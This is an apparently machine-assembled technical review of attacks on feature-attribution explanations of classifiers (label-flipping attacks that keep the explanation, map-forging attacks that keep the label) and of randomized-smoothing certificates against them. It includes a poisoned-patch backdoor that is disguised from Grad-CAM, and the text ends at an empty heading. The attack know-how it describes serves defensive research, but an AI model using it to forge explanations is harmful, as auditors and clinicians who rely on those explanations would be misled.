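# Certified robustness of feature explanations against attacks that keep the prediction and attacks that keep the explanation

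## What are feature explanations, and in which two ways can they be attacked?

A feature attribution scores each feature of an input by how much it contributed to a model's prediction. The features may be the words of a sentence, the pixels of an image or the columns of a table. The model is usually a classifier, a program that assigns one of several labels to each input. Most classifiers of interest are deep neural networks, and people want attributions because nobody can read a network's learned parameters as a chain of reasons. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, a doctoral thesis on attacks against explanations, notes that European data protection law and the EU's AI Act both require explanations of automated decisions. Attributions have also helped find faults in models. In one well-known case, they revealed that an image classifier had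 been recognizing horses by a photographer's watermark.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a text example, using a network trained to sort questions by the kind of answer they call for. For "how many townships have a population above 50?", the network predicted "numeric", and the attribution highlighted "how many", as a person would expect. Attribution also showed that the network wrongly treated the name "charles" as evidence for the label "yes/no".

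For images, the scores form a map that software can lay over the picture. The same authors computed scores for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The scores were concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, positive around the rim of each lesion and negative inside it, which suggests that the network relied on the boundary. A retina specialist can compare such a map with their own reading of the photograph and decide whether to trust the grade.

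### Ways of computing the scores

Write f(x) for the model's numerical output for the label under explanation, where the input x has d features.

The *gradient* of f at x gives the rate at which the output changes when each feature changes by a tiny amount. The simplest attributions use this rate directly or multiply it by the feature's value. Their known flaw is that they are zero wherever the function is flat, even if the feature affected the output. For example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, even though the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0.

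Sundararajan and colleagues proposed *integrated gradients* as the fix. The method compares the input x with a baseline input b that carries no signal, such as a black image. The score of feature i is (xᵢ − bᵢ) times the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from b to x. Computing this average takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations in practice.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. A feature's score is the average change in f when that feature is added to those already present, taken over all orders in which the features can be added. Computing the scores exactly requires evaluating f on all 2^d subsets of the features, so practical tools estimate them from random samples of the subsets.

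*LIME* cuts the input into segments, blanks out random selections of them, records the classifier's output each time and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the scores. According to Noppel, LIME runs the classifier about 2,000 times per explanation by default.

*Class activation maps* work on image networks whose layers preserve the locations of patterns in the image. The method takes a late layer of this kind, adds up its maps with weights specific to one label, and enlarges the sum to the size of the image. Grad-CAM, a widely used variant, derives the weights from gradients. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, it highlights the dog for the label "labrador" and the cat for "tabby cat".

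These methods can disagree on the same input, and experiments do little to settle which one is right. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished faults in the attribution method from faults in the model, or from the side effects of giving the model unnatural inputs. They instead relied on axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have. One of these axioms, completeness, is important for attacks.

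Completeness requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(b), the model's output minus its output on the baseline. Suppose a made-up spam filter receives the three-word message "free prize Tuesday". Its output for "spam" is 0.10 with no words, 0.40 with "free" alone, 0.30 with "prize" alone, and 0.90 with both. Adding "Tuesday" to any selection lowers the output by 0.05, so the whole message gets 0.85. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders in which the words can be added. "Free" contributes 0.30 if it is added before "prize" and 0.60 if it is added after, which averages to 0.45. "Prize" contributes 0.20 or 0.50, which averages to 0.35. "Tuesday" always contributes −0.05. The scores sum to 0.45 + 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.75, which equals f(x) − f(b) = 0.85 − 0.10.

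Completeness is also called "efficiency" (*Integrated Gradient Correlation*, 2024) and "local accuracy" or "additivity" (*Explainable AI for Trees*, 2019). Some versions have no baseline term, so the scores add up to the output itself. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy completeness, but plain gradients do not. In the flat example above, the output rose by 1 and the only feature scored 0.

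Attributions with the same total can divide it differently. Suppose a model f outputs the smaller of its two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credit the whole rise to the first feature, because it is the smaller one and so determines the output, while Shapley values give each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between these two answers "somewhat subjective". Further axioms can restrict the choice. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the SHAP method, proved that within a broad class of additive attributions only Shapley values combine local accuracy with two other properties. The first is that absent features score zero, and the second, consistency, is that a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes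 at least as much as before.

### Three kinds of attack

An attacker can usually make a neural network return a wrong label by changing the input so slightly that a person could overlook it. An explanation is another output of the same system, and an attacker can target it too.

F(x) is the label the model predicts for input x, E(x) is the explanation of that label, and x′ is the input after the attacker changes it. *SoK*, a 2024 survey of these attacks by Noppel and Wressnegger, sorts them by how they affect F and E.

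| Attack | Held fixed | Changed | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | the label | the explanation | F(x′) = F(x), E(x′) far from E(x) |
| Explanation-preserving | the explanation, or at least the low scores of the altered features | the label | F(x′) ≠ F(x), E(x′) close to E(x) |
| Dual | neither | both, to what the attacker wants | F(x′) and E(x′) both as the attacker chose |

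In a prediction-preserving attack on the retina network, the grade would stay the same while the map moved from the lesions to healthy tissue. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) illustrates the explanation-preserving attack with text. The attacker swaps a few words of a sentence and the label flips, but the swapped words keep their low scores, so a reader of the explanation has no reason to look at them. In a dual attack, the label flips and the map shows what the attacker chooses, perhaps a region that makes the wrong label look plausible. Leaving both the label and the explanation unchanged does not count as an attack.

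The categories are not always sharply separated. Suppose an attacker pastes a small patch into an image to flip the label and also suppresses the explanation scores on the patch. The explanation barely differs from that of the clean image, but Noppel treats this as altering the explanation because the attacker controls the scores at a chosen place. In the table above, it belongs with the explanation-preserving attacks because the aim is to hide the changed features. Noppel also covers attackers who poison the training data, tamper with the model or replace the whole system. The certificates discussed below concern an attacker who can change only the input.

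When the label changes, there is good reason for a faithful explanation to change too, since E(x) explains why x is classified as a dog and E(x′) may explain why x′ is classified as a cat. Noppel and Wressnegger use this point to justify definitions of robustness that compare explanations only between inputs with the same label. Those definitions don't cover attackers who aim to change the label.

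### Two meanings of "explanation-preserving guarantee"

The phrase "explanation-preserving guarantee" has two nearly opposite meanings. It can mean a proof that the explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly, which defends against prediction-preserving attacks. It can also mean a proof of safety against explanation-preserving attacks, so that nobody can flip the label while keeping the altered features out of the explanation.

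From here on, *stability certificate* means a proof that the explanation stays nearly the same. For a fixed limit ε on the input change and a fixed tolerance τ, it shows that E(x′) differs from E(x) by at most τ for every x′ within ε of x. Many versions add the condition F(x′) = F(x).

*Certified detection* is a proof that the explanation exposes the attacker's changes. For every x′ that differs from x in at most T features and has F(x′) ≠ F(x), it guarantees that the top-scoring features in E(x′) include at least a stated number of those the attacker modified. Wang and Jia aim for such a proof. In their abstract, they promise protection against "privacy-preserving attacks", almost certainly a misprint for "explanation-preserving".

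A method that succeeds at one of these tasks can fail at the other. For example, a method that returned the same map for every input would be certified as perfectly stable, but it would also help an explanation-preserving attacker, because no change to the input would alter the map. Noppel likewise concludes that a defender who enforces the stability definitions in the literature helps an attacker who wants the explanation to stay the same. According to Wang and Jia, theoretical work on robust attribution has nonetheless dealt largely with prediction-preserving attacks.

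### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every input change within a stated limit. It therefore rules out even attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within that limit. Testing a defense against known attacks can show only that those attacks failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that stronger attackers later broke many defenses that had withstood every attack researchers had tried.

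Exact certification methods determine whether a harmful change exists within the limit. Conservative methods either prove that no harmful change exists or decline to answer, sometimes even when the input is safe, so a missing certificate is not evidence of a successful attack. By 2019, exact methods had not scaled beyond moderately sized networks. Cohen and colleagues instead used randomized smoothing, a conservative method that certifies a classifier's label. Some certificates for explanations use the same construction.

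Smoothing replaces the original classifier with a vote. Take the input x, make many copies, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every copy, and run the original classifier on each. The smoothed classifier returns the label that comes up most often. Let pA be the probability of that winning label under the noise, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The theorem is that the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every change whose Euclidean length is less than

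R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, and R comes to about 0.32.

The case of two labels shows why. The noisy copies form a cloud centered on x, and the classifier gives 90% of them the winning label. The attacker shifts the center of the cloud to bring that share down to one half. Among all classifiers that give the winning label 90% at x, the one most favorable to the attacker has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. That boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from x, a distance of 1.28 × 0.25 = 0.32. After a shorter shift, this classifier still gives more than half the copies the winning label, and every other classifier with the same 90% gives it to at least as many. This holds however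 the classifier works inside, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that the two probabilities alone can guarantee.

In practice, one has to estimate pA by sampling. The experiments used 100,000 noisy copies of each input to compute a lower bound for pA, and set pB to one minus that bound. Each resulting certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of giving too large a radius. Sampling also limits the certified radius to roughly 4σ with 100,000 copies, even if every copy gets the same label.

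Smoothing reduces accuracy and takes time. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the 2019 experiments certified the correct label at radius 0.5 for 49% of test images, using a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of them without any attack. At radius 3.0, the certified share was 12%. Each certificate took 110 seconds. More noise allows larger radii but blurs the input, so more of the votes are wrong. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original network remains as fragile as before, and it places no constraint on E.

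### Sparse and dense changes

Every certificate depends on how it measures the size of a change, and three measures are common. The l0 size is the number of features that changed. The l2 size is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The l∞ (l-infinity) size is the largest absolute change to any feature. If an attacker changes three features by 0.3, 0 and −0.4, the l0 size is 2, the l2 size is 0.5 and the l∞ size is 0.4.

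A limit on l0 describes *sparse* perturbations, in which the attacker may change only a few features, but by any amount. This fits text, where an attacker replaces whole words. Limits on l2 or l∞ describe *dense* perturbations, which are small changes that may affect every feature, like faint noise over a photograph.

A certificate in one measure may guarantee little in another. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step of the usual 256 brightness levels is 1/255. The radius of 0.32 from the example then allows a change of about 82 levels to a single value, or between 2 and 3 levels to each of a thousand values. Shifting all 150,528 color values of a 224 by 224 pixel image by one level, which no viewer would notice, gives an l2 size of about 1.5, far outside the certified radius.

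The random subspace method is the counterpart of Gaussian smoothing for sparse changes. It classifies many random subsets of the features, with the rest masked out, and takes a majority vote. Suppose a text has 100 words, each subset holds 10 of them, and the attacker swaps 2 words. About 81% of the subsets contain neither swapped word, so their votes cannot change. If there are two labels and the winner had 75% of the votes, it keeps at least 56%, so the predicted label doesn't change. Wang and Jia built their certified detection on this method. Their guarantee therefore covers an attacker who changes a few features arbitrarily, but not one who spreads faint noise over a whole image.

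## How well do the two kinds of attack work, and who is harmed by each?

Both kinds of attack succeed almost every time against an undefended image classifier if the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Noppel and three co-authors made the most direct comparison by running all the attacks against the same three networks. The networks classified CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and Grad-CAM produced the maps explaining their predictions. The attacker could change every color value by up to 8/255, which is hard to see. In some attacks, the attacker tried to make the map show a square unrelated to the image. Seven people judged sample maps to set how closely a map had to match the square for the attack to count as a success.

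| Attacker's goal | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 92% | original map |
| Change the label, ignore the explanation | 5% | correlation with the original map 0.68 |
| Change the label, keep the explanation | 0% | correlation with the original map 0.997 |
| Keep the label, show the square | 100% | square appears for 99.8% of images |
| Change the label, show the square | 0% | square appears for 99.8% of images |

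The 100% is higher than the accuracy on clean images because the attack pushes predictions toward the correct label, which corrects the model's mistakes. When the attacker kept the label and moved the map as far as possible from the original, the correlation fell to −0.47, meaning that regions that had scored high now tended to score low.

### Keeping the label and changing the explanation

In an early demonstration, *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) presented attacks that changed an image's attribution map without changing the predicted label. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) showed that barely visible changes to an image can turn its attribution map into any map the attacker chooses. The network's probabilities for all labels stayed about the same, so someone checking only the predictions would not have noticed the attack.

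Because the decision does not change, the attack harms people who rely on the reasons given for it. An auditor who checks whether a lending model uses a forbidden feature may approve a model that does. A rejected applicant may get a false reason and spend months correcting the wrong thing. The attacker in such cases could be the operator. Noppel and Wressnegger list hiding unfair or biased reasoning as a possible goal, but they discuss this for attackers who control the whole system, not just the input.

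Security analysts are also at risk because they use attributions to decide which alerts to pursue. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested random forests and XGBoost, two kinds of model that combine many decision trees, on one dataset of phishing web addresses and three of network traffic. The attacks could move each feature by up to 0.3 of its standard deviation. On the phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy was 98.1% on clean inputs and averaged 98.0% over the range of attack strengths, but its SHAP scores still drifted. Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that an attack too weak to fool the classifier can still mislead the analyst, who may then investigate the wrong features and apply the wrong remedy.

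XGBoost's predictions held because this attack works badly on tree models, and a stronger one cut the average accuracy on the phishing data to 36%. The drift is also hard to judge, because the study's stability index only compares a model's drift at each attack strength with the same model's drift at the greatest strength. XGBoost's index of 0.11 on the phishing data means that its drift averaged 89% of its maximum, so it set in under weak attacks, but that maximum could have been large or small. Random forests had higher indices than XGBoost on all four datasets in the main run, but when Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the experiment with five random seeds, that order held for all five seeds on only one dataset. Their attacks also changed each feature independently, so some altered records may describe network traffic that could not exist.

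### Explanations as attack detectors, and how attackers evade them

An attacker who aims only at the label usually disturbs the explanation as a side effect, as the correlation of 0.68 in the table shows. Some defenders have therefore used explanations to detect manipulated inputs. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) computed SHAP values for a classifier's internal layers and trained a second network to use these values to tell normal images from attacked ones. They reported high accuracy on two standard image datasets, and the detector generalized well across attack methods. *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) took the same approach with 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked photographs from ImageNet. Two off-the-shelf classifiers recognized attacked images from their SHAP values with 99.0% to 99.9% accuracy on the 20% of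 the data held out for testing.

The attacks in the 2020 experiment were designed to change the label, not to evade detection. The detector receives only the SHAP values. If an attacker changes the label but keeps those values the same, the detector gets the same input as for the clean image and must return the same verdict, "no attack". In practice the values match only approximately, which leaves differences that a detector could use. Even when a map looks unchanged at the input, the values may differ in the internal layers that Fidel and colleagues used. But an attacker who knows what a detector measures can try to preserve that too.

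Such attacks exist for several types of data. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) demonstrated attacks on image classifiers that both change the label and control the explanation. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made classifiers of time series, such as heart recordings, output labels chosen by the attacker while the explanations stayed consistent with the original label.

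An attack that keeps the explanation makes the decision wrong while the explanation, which should have helped expose the error, still looks normal. Wang and colleagues point out that clinicians in intensive care and heart monitoring rely on explanations to validate alarms and decide whether to act. A clinician who sees a plausible explanation beside a false diagnosis has less reason to doubt it, and any harm falls on the patient.

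Noppel also measured how well an attacker can hide the altered part of an image from the explanation. This attacker was stronger than one who changes only inputs, because they had also poisoned the training data so that the model gave a chosen label to any image with a certain small patch. Grad-CAM normally exposes such a patch, and the pixels that scored above half the maximum covered 95% of it. After the attacker disguised the patch, pixels above that threshold covered only 5% of it, and the patch still produced the chosen label every time. With plain gradients, such pixels covered only 2% of the patch even without a disguise, so some attribution methods would be poor detectors anyway.

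Researchers have so far measured little of this harm in real use. Noppel calls for user studies of how forged explanations deceive human analysts, and for work with practitioners to connect the known attacks to concrete applications.

### Training models to resist both

The standard defense against attacks on the label is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and trains it on the attacked inputs with their correct labels. Noppel and his co-authors asked whether doing the same for explanations helps. Their explanation-aware versions use attacks that also take the explanation into account, and penalize the model when its explanation map for an attacked image differs from the original model's map for the clean image.

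The team compared three ordinary methods (PGD-AT, TRADES and MART) with explanation-aware versions of each, marked "X-" below, and with an earlier explanation-aware method called RAR. They also tested ATEX and CRC, which stabilize explanations without training on worst-case attacks. They then ran a new attack on each defended model, with settings tuned to that model. The explanation-aware methods had the advantage of training against the same goal the attacker later pursued.

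| Defense | Accuracy when the attacker changes the label and keeps the explanation | Images for which the attacker keeps the label and forces the square | Training time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.8% | – |
| PGD-AT | 35% | 0.3% | 91 s |
| TRADES | 31% | 0.3% | 96 s |
| MART | 38% | 0.1% | 95 s |
| X-PGD-AT | 37% | 99.9% | 607 s |
| X-TRADES | 32% | 0.2% | 589 s |
| X-MART | 38% | 69% | 606 s |
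| RAR | 34% | 98% | 612 s |
| ATEX | 3% | 31% | 757 s |
| CRC | 1% | 38% | 120 s |

The ordinary methods don't train on attacks against explanations, but they did about as well as the explanation-aware methods against explanation-preserving attacks. They did far better than three of the four explanation-aware methods against prediction-preserving attacks, and took about a sixth of the time. The explanation-aware methods did better only in accuracy on clean images, which was often above 80%, compared with 75% to 80% for the ordinary methods. Noppel leaves open why training on labels alone protects the explanations so well.

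The failures of X-PGD-AT, X-MART and RAR in the third column may be due more to tuning than to the principle behind them, since the team's search found no satisfactory training settings for them against this goal. These failures contradict the thesis's closing summary, in which the attacker's success in forcing the square falls from 100% to about 0%. The summary is correct when the attacker also changes the label, but not for these three methods when the label stays the same.

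The team also tested whether training against one kind of attack protected against the other, and it did so in only one direction. When the attacker kept the label and aimed for the square, the attack succeeded on almost none of the images against explanation-aware models trained against explanation-preserving attacks. When the attacker changed the label and preserved the explanation, models trained only against prediction-preserving attacks kept 0% to 15% accuracy, compared with 32% to 38% for models trained against that attack.

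X-TRADES is the clearest example, because its training against prediction-preserving attacks did work. The attacker could force the square into the explanation on only 0.2% of images, but the same models were just 3% accurate under explanation-preserving attacks. This is because prediction-preserving attacks never push the model toward a wrong label, so training on them does not teach it to resist attacks that do.

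Models trained against attacks that make the explanation map highlight the left half of the image also resisted attacks that make it highlight the right half, and vice versa. The attacker succeeded on at most 1% of images.

### Why tests leave a need for proofs

MART was the most accurate of the ordinary methods against explanation-preserving attacks, but it still mislabeled 62% of the attacked images, compared with 25% of clean ones. The explanation maps of the attacked images had an average correlation of 0.88 with the clean maps, so a person comparing the two might well see nothing wrong.

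These figures could also be too favorable to the defender, because accuracy under attack depends on how strong the attack is. Before the main experiments, Noppel's team tried three versions of the explanation-preserving attack on undefended networks, all with the same goal and the same limit on the change. Accuracy was 63% under the weakest version and 0% under the strongest. A researcher who tried only the weakest version would have concluded that an undefended model was more robust than any of the defended models turned out to be in the final tests. Rajhans and Khawarev's results for XGBoost also depended heavily on the attack, with 98% under one and 36% under another.

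The defense results also cover only one collection of small images, one network design and one explanation method. Noppel notes that adversarial training works mainly against the types of attack that the developer anticipated. He argues that the way out of this arms race is to design methods with robustness guarantees, or at least quantified uncertainty, and that research on feature attributions is behind in doing so. Work on counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to differ to get another label, is already moving in that direction. In their earlier survey, Noppel and Wressnegger called "What robustness guarantees can we provide for post-hoc explanation methods?" the most pressing open question. Post-hoc methods explain a model after its training is complete.

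## How can adding noise certify that an explanation stays the same?

Randomized smoothing certifies a label by classifying many noisy copies of an input and taking a majority vote. An explanation is harder to certify because it is a map of thousands of scores, and even a tiny change to the input usually shifts some of them. Researchers therefore had to choose which aspect of the map should stay the same. The first certificate covered the list of top-scoring features, and later ones cover the direction of the whole map or whether each pixel counts as important. All of them run an attribution method on many noisy copies and combine the results into one smoothed map.

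Adding noise helps because averaging over noisy copies of an image limits how fast the result can change. Let h(x) be any number between 0 and 1 computed from an image x, such as the score of one pixel, and let h̄(x) be its average over copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If an attacker moves x by a distance δ, then Φ⁻¹(h̄(x)) changes by at most δ/σ. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in certificates, points out that this limit depends only on the noise level and not on the model. The average of a gradient map over noisy copies therefore changes gradually, even if the map itself jumps from one pattern to another at the slightest change to the image.

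### Certifying the list of top features

Levine, Singla and Feizi proved this limit for attribution scores in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019). Their proof treats a score of 0.7 as a "yes" that occurs with probability 0.7, so the argument that Cohen and colleagues used for labels also applies to scores.

Suppose two pixels have smoothed scores s₁ and s₂, with s₁ the larger. An attacker who moves the image by at most ρ can lower Φ⁻¹(s₁) by ρ/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(s₂) by the same amount. The first pixel therefore stays ahead as long as

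Φ⁻¹(s₁) − Φ⁻¹(s₂) ≥ 2ρ/σ.

For scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the left side is 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.37 after rounding. With σ = 0.25, no change of length up to 0.17 can reverse the order of the two pixels.

A certificate for the whole list follows from a counting argument. Suppose an attack leaves fewer than seven of the ten highest-scoring pixels in the top ten. Then at least four other pixels have entered the top ten, and at least one of them originally ranked 14th or lower. At least one of the original top seven has also dropped out, so the lower-ranked pixel overtook it. If the 7th and 13th largest scores are too far apart for that to happen, at least seven of the ten pixels are certain to stay. In general, the certified overlap for the top K is the largest i for which the scores ranked i and 2K − i are far enough apart.

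The certificate has to allow for sampling error because one can only average over a finite number of noisy copies. Levine and colleagues started from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image to make the maps less grainy. Its inventors recommended 50 copies. For an image with 150,528 color values, the possible error with 50 copies is 0.395 per score, so two scores on a scale from 0 to 1 would have to differ by at least 0.79 to certify their order. With 8,192 copies, the error falls to 0.031.

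Even then, plain SmoothGrad certified almost nothing. For a variant that averages squared gradients, the best certified overlap was 0.023% of the top features. Levine and colleagues solved this with Sparsified SmoothGrad, which simplifies each noisy copy's map before averaging. It sets the top-scoring pixels (for example, the top 10%) to 1 and the rest to 0, so a pixel's smoothed score is the share of copies in which it was among the top-scoring pixels. Setting only the low scores to 0 didn't help much, but also capping the top 1% of scores gave certificates nearly as good as those from full Sparsified SmoothGrad. A few extreme scores had probably compressed the others into a narrow range near zero, where they were too close together to tell apart.

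The simplified map also has a guarantee for single pixels. If the cut is set at the top K/2 pixels, a pixel that ranks above the cut in at least half of the noisy copies will stay among the top K of the smoothed map, provided there are many copies and the attacker's change is much smaller than σ.

Levine and colleagues computed certificates for 64 ImageNet photographs, using the top 20% of the color values and changes of length up to 0.03. With color values scaled from 0 to 1, the largest such change could shift one value by about 8 gray levels, or every value by about 0.02 of a level. The certificates were no longer trivial, but for larger changes they guaranteed much less overlap than actual attacks left.

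The team also tested whether training a network to resist attacks on its labels would protect its explanations. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this training barely helped. 58.5% of the top features survived an attack on the explanation, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary network. In Noppel's later experiments, however, such training protected Grad-CAM maps very well. The two studies differ in the images, the attribution method, the size of the change and the attacker's goal, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

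Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, give a theoretical reason not to rely on guarantees about predictions. They construct two models that differ only in the weight on one feature, which is zero in all the data used for certification. The models have identical accuracy and confidence on that data, but their sensitivity maps differ, and so do their predictions when that feature is nonzero. The paper counts certified robustness among the guarantees that fail to detect the difference. That claim is too strong for smoothing, because the added noise makes the feature nonzero and so can reveal the difference.

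### A bound from differential privacy

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, used differential privacy to certify overlap in a different way. Differential privacy was invented to limit what a published statistic reveals about any one person in a database. It adds enough noise that the output has nearly the same probability distribution whether or not that person's data are included. Here the image takes the place of the database, and a small change to the image by an attacker should leave the distribution of explanations almost the same.

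The Rényi divergence of order α measures how different two distributions P and Q are:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α].

For Gaussian noise on two images a distance L apart, the divergence is αL²/(2σ²). Computing an explanation from each noisy image can't increase the divergence, so the same limit applies to the explanations. Liu and colleagues then combine the maps from the noisy copies by a weighted vote. In each map, a pixel receives a fixed weight for its rank, with larger weights for higher ranks, and the final map averages each pixel's weights across the copies.

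To push the overlap of the top k features below a share β, an attacker must replace a certain number of pixels in the top k with pixels from outside it. Liu and colleagues compute the smallest divergence at which this is possible. If the noise keeps the divergence below that value, the overlap is guaranteed to stay at β or above.

They also extended the method to l∞ changes, which may shift every color value a little, and this is where they report a much tighter bound than Levine and colleagues. An l∞ change of 0.03 can have a Euclidean length of 0.03 × √150,528, or about 11.6, and an l2 certificate for a length of 0.03 is useless against it. Liu and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with a flatter-topped distribution to avoid this loss. With σ = 0.1, they report the following shares of top features kept:

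| Largest change to any value | Certified share | Share kept under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| 0.03 | 50.8% | 65.6% |
| 0.04 | 27.1% | 62.8% |

But the l∞ bound doesn't hold as stated. The proof computes the divergence for a shift in a single value and applies it to the whole image, but the divergences of all the shifted values add up. The guarantee is meant to cover any attribution method, including one that returns one map when an image's average brightness is below some threshold and a completely different map when it is above. Brightening every value by 0.03 raises the average by 0.03. The noise is independent for each of the 150,528 values, so it almost cancels out and moves the average by only about 0.0003. For an image just below the threshold, nearly all noisy copies would get the first map before the attack and the second map after it, leaving no overlap.

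The l2 version with Gaussian noise doesn't have this flaw, because its total divergence depends only on the length of the change. However, it may well not be tighter than the certificate of Levine and colleagues. According to *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, bounds like those of Cohen and colleagues have performed better for classifiers than bounds based on differential privacy or Rényi divergence.

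The weighted vote may still be useful without the proof. In attack tests on photographs of everyday objects, it kept about 10% more of the top features than Sparsified SmoothGrad. With 15 noisy copies, it kept 60.8% and Sparsified SmoothGrad kept 47.7%. The attacks targeted the unsmoothed gradient map, so neither method was tested against an attack designed to defeat it.

### Certifying the direction of the whole map

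A top-k overlap depends only on which scores are largest. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) instead treat each map as a vector with one coordinate per feature and compare two maps by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the maps have the same proportions and 0 if they are at right angles.

Their noise is uniform over a ball of radius r around the image, and the smoothed map h(x) is the average of the attribution g over that ball. Let M be an upper limit on the length of g, and let ε be the largest allowed length of the attacker's change. The theorem guarantees a cosine of at least

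T = ‖h(x)‖ / √(‖h(x)‖² + M²V_U²/V_S²).

V_S is the volume of one ball, and V_U is the volume that belongs to only one of the two balls centered on the original and the attacked image.

If the balls overlap a lot, the two smoothed maps average over mostly the same points. The shared region contributes equally to both maps, so only the unshared regions can make them differ. Since the length of g never exceeds M, the difference between the maps has length at most MV_U/V_S. The last step is to find how far adding a vector of that length can turn h(x).

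In this last step, Wang and Kong wrongly conclude that the worst case is a difference at right angles to h(x). A difference that points slightly backward turns the map further. If h(x) has length 1 and the difference has length 0.5, a right angle gives a cosine of 0.894, while the true minimum is 0.866. The correct bound is √(1 − (MV_U/V_S)²/‖h(x)‖²), and it exists only if the difference is shorter than h(x). If the difference can be longer, it can reverse the map completely, so no similarity can be guaranteed.

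The corrected theorem gives no guarantee for any of the values Wang and Kong report. T falls below 0.71 exactly when the difference can be longer than h(x), and the guarantee then no longer holds. Their certified cosines are all below this threshold, at 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet. They attacked 200,000 images for each MNIST setting and found no violation, but this doesn't prove the stated bound, because stronger attacks might break it.

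The ImageNet values have another problem. Two balls of radius 3.5 whose centers are 0.5 apart share 89% of their volume in three dimensions but practically none in ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions, so the proof gives no useful guarantee. Wang and Kong report that ImageNet needs a radius of 48 to reach a cosine of 0.8 against changes of length 0.5. The corrected bound requires a radius of about 250 even in the best case, where h(x) is as long as M allows. That would add noise of about 0.65 to every color value, enough to hide the picture.

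The choice of M may explain part of the discrepancy. Wang and Kong consider integrated gradients well bounded because they satisfy completeness, but completeness limits only the sum of the scores. For example, scores of 5 and −4.5 add up to 0.5 but still form a long vector.

Uniform noise made explanations harder to attack in some of the experiments. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, it raised the share of top features that remained top features after an attack on integrated gradients from 47% to 53%. For two of the three networks already trained for robustness, it lowered that share by about 3 percentage points.

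### Certifying each pixel

A doctor can't tell from a single number for a whole image which parts of a map to trust. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately. It borrows a smoothing method from image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, and uses two labels, "important" and "unimportant".

The procedure has four steps:

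1. Make n copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Compute an attribution map for every copy, and mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. For each pixel, count how many copies gave it each mark.
4. If the evidence shows that one mark has a probability above a threshold τ, certify the pixel with that mark. Otherwise abstain, and color the pixel gray.

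The certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

This again follows from the limit on how fast an average can change. A pixel with a share above τ starts more than Φ⁻¹(τ) standard deviations above the halfway point, and a change of length δ can lower it by at most δ/σ. The mark therefore keeps its majority for every change shorter than R. This certificate compares each pixel with a fixed value, so the attacker can shift only one side of the comparison, whereas both sides can move in the certificate of Levine and colleagues.

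An attacker within the radius may be able to turn parts of the map gray, but can't turn a certified important pixel into a certified unimportant one. For example, a certified pixel's share could drop from 80% to 60%, and with τ = 0.75 the procedure would then abstain. Anani and colleagues therefore state the result a little too strongly when they say that a certified pixel keeps its certified mark after the attack.

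With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.25 × 0.674, or about 0.17. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this covers a change of about 43 gray levels to a single color value. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, it covers only 0.11 of a level each. Ordinary image files can't store a change that small, and the attacks in Noppel's experiments could shift every value by 8 levels. The certificate is useful against an attacker who alters a few values, but it covers almost none of the faint, widespread changes that attacks on images typically use.

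More noise or a stricter threshold would increase the radius, but either would usually leave more pixels gray.

### Which attribution methods earn certificates

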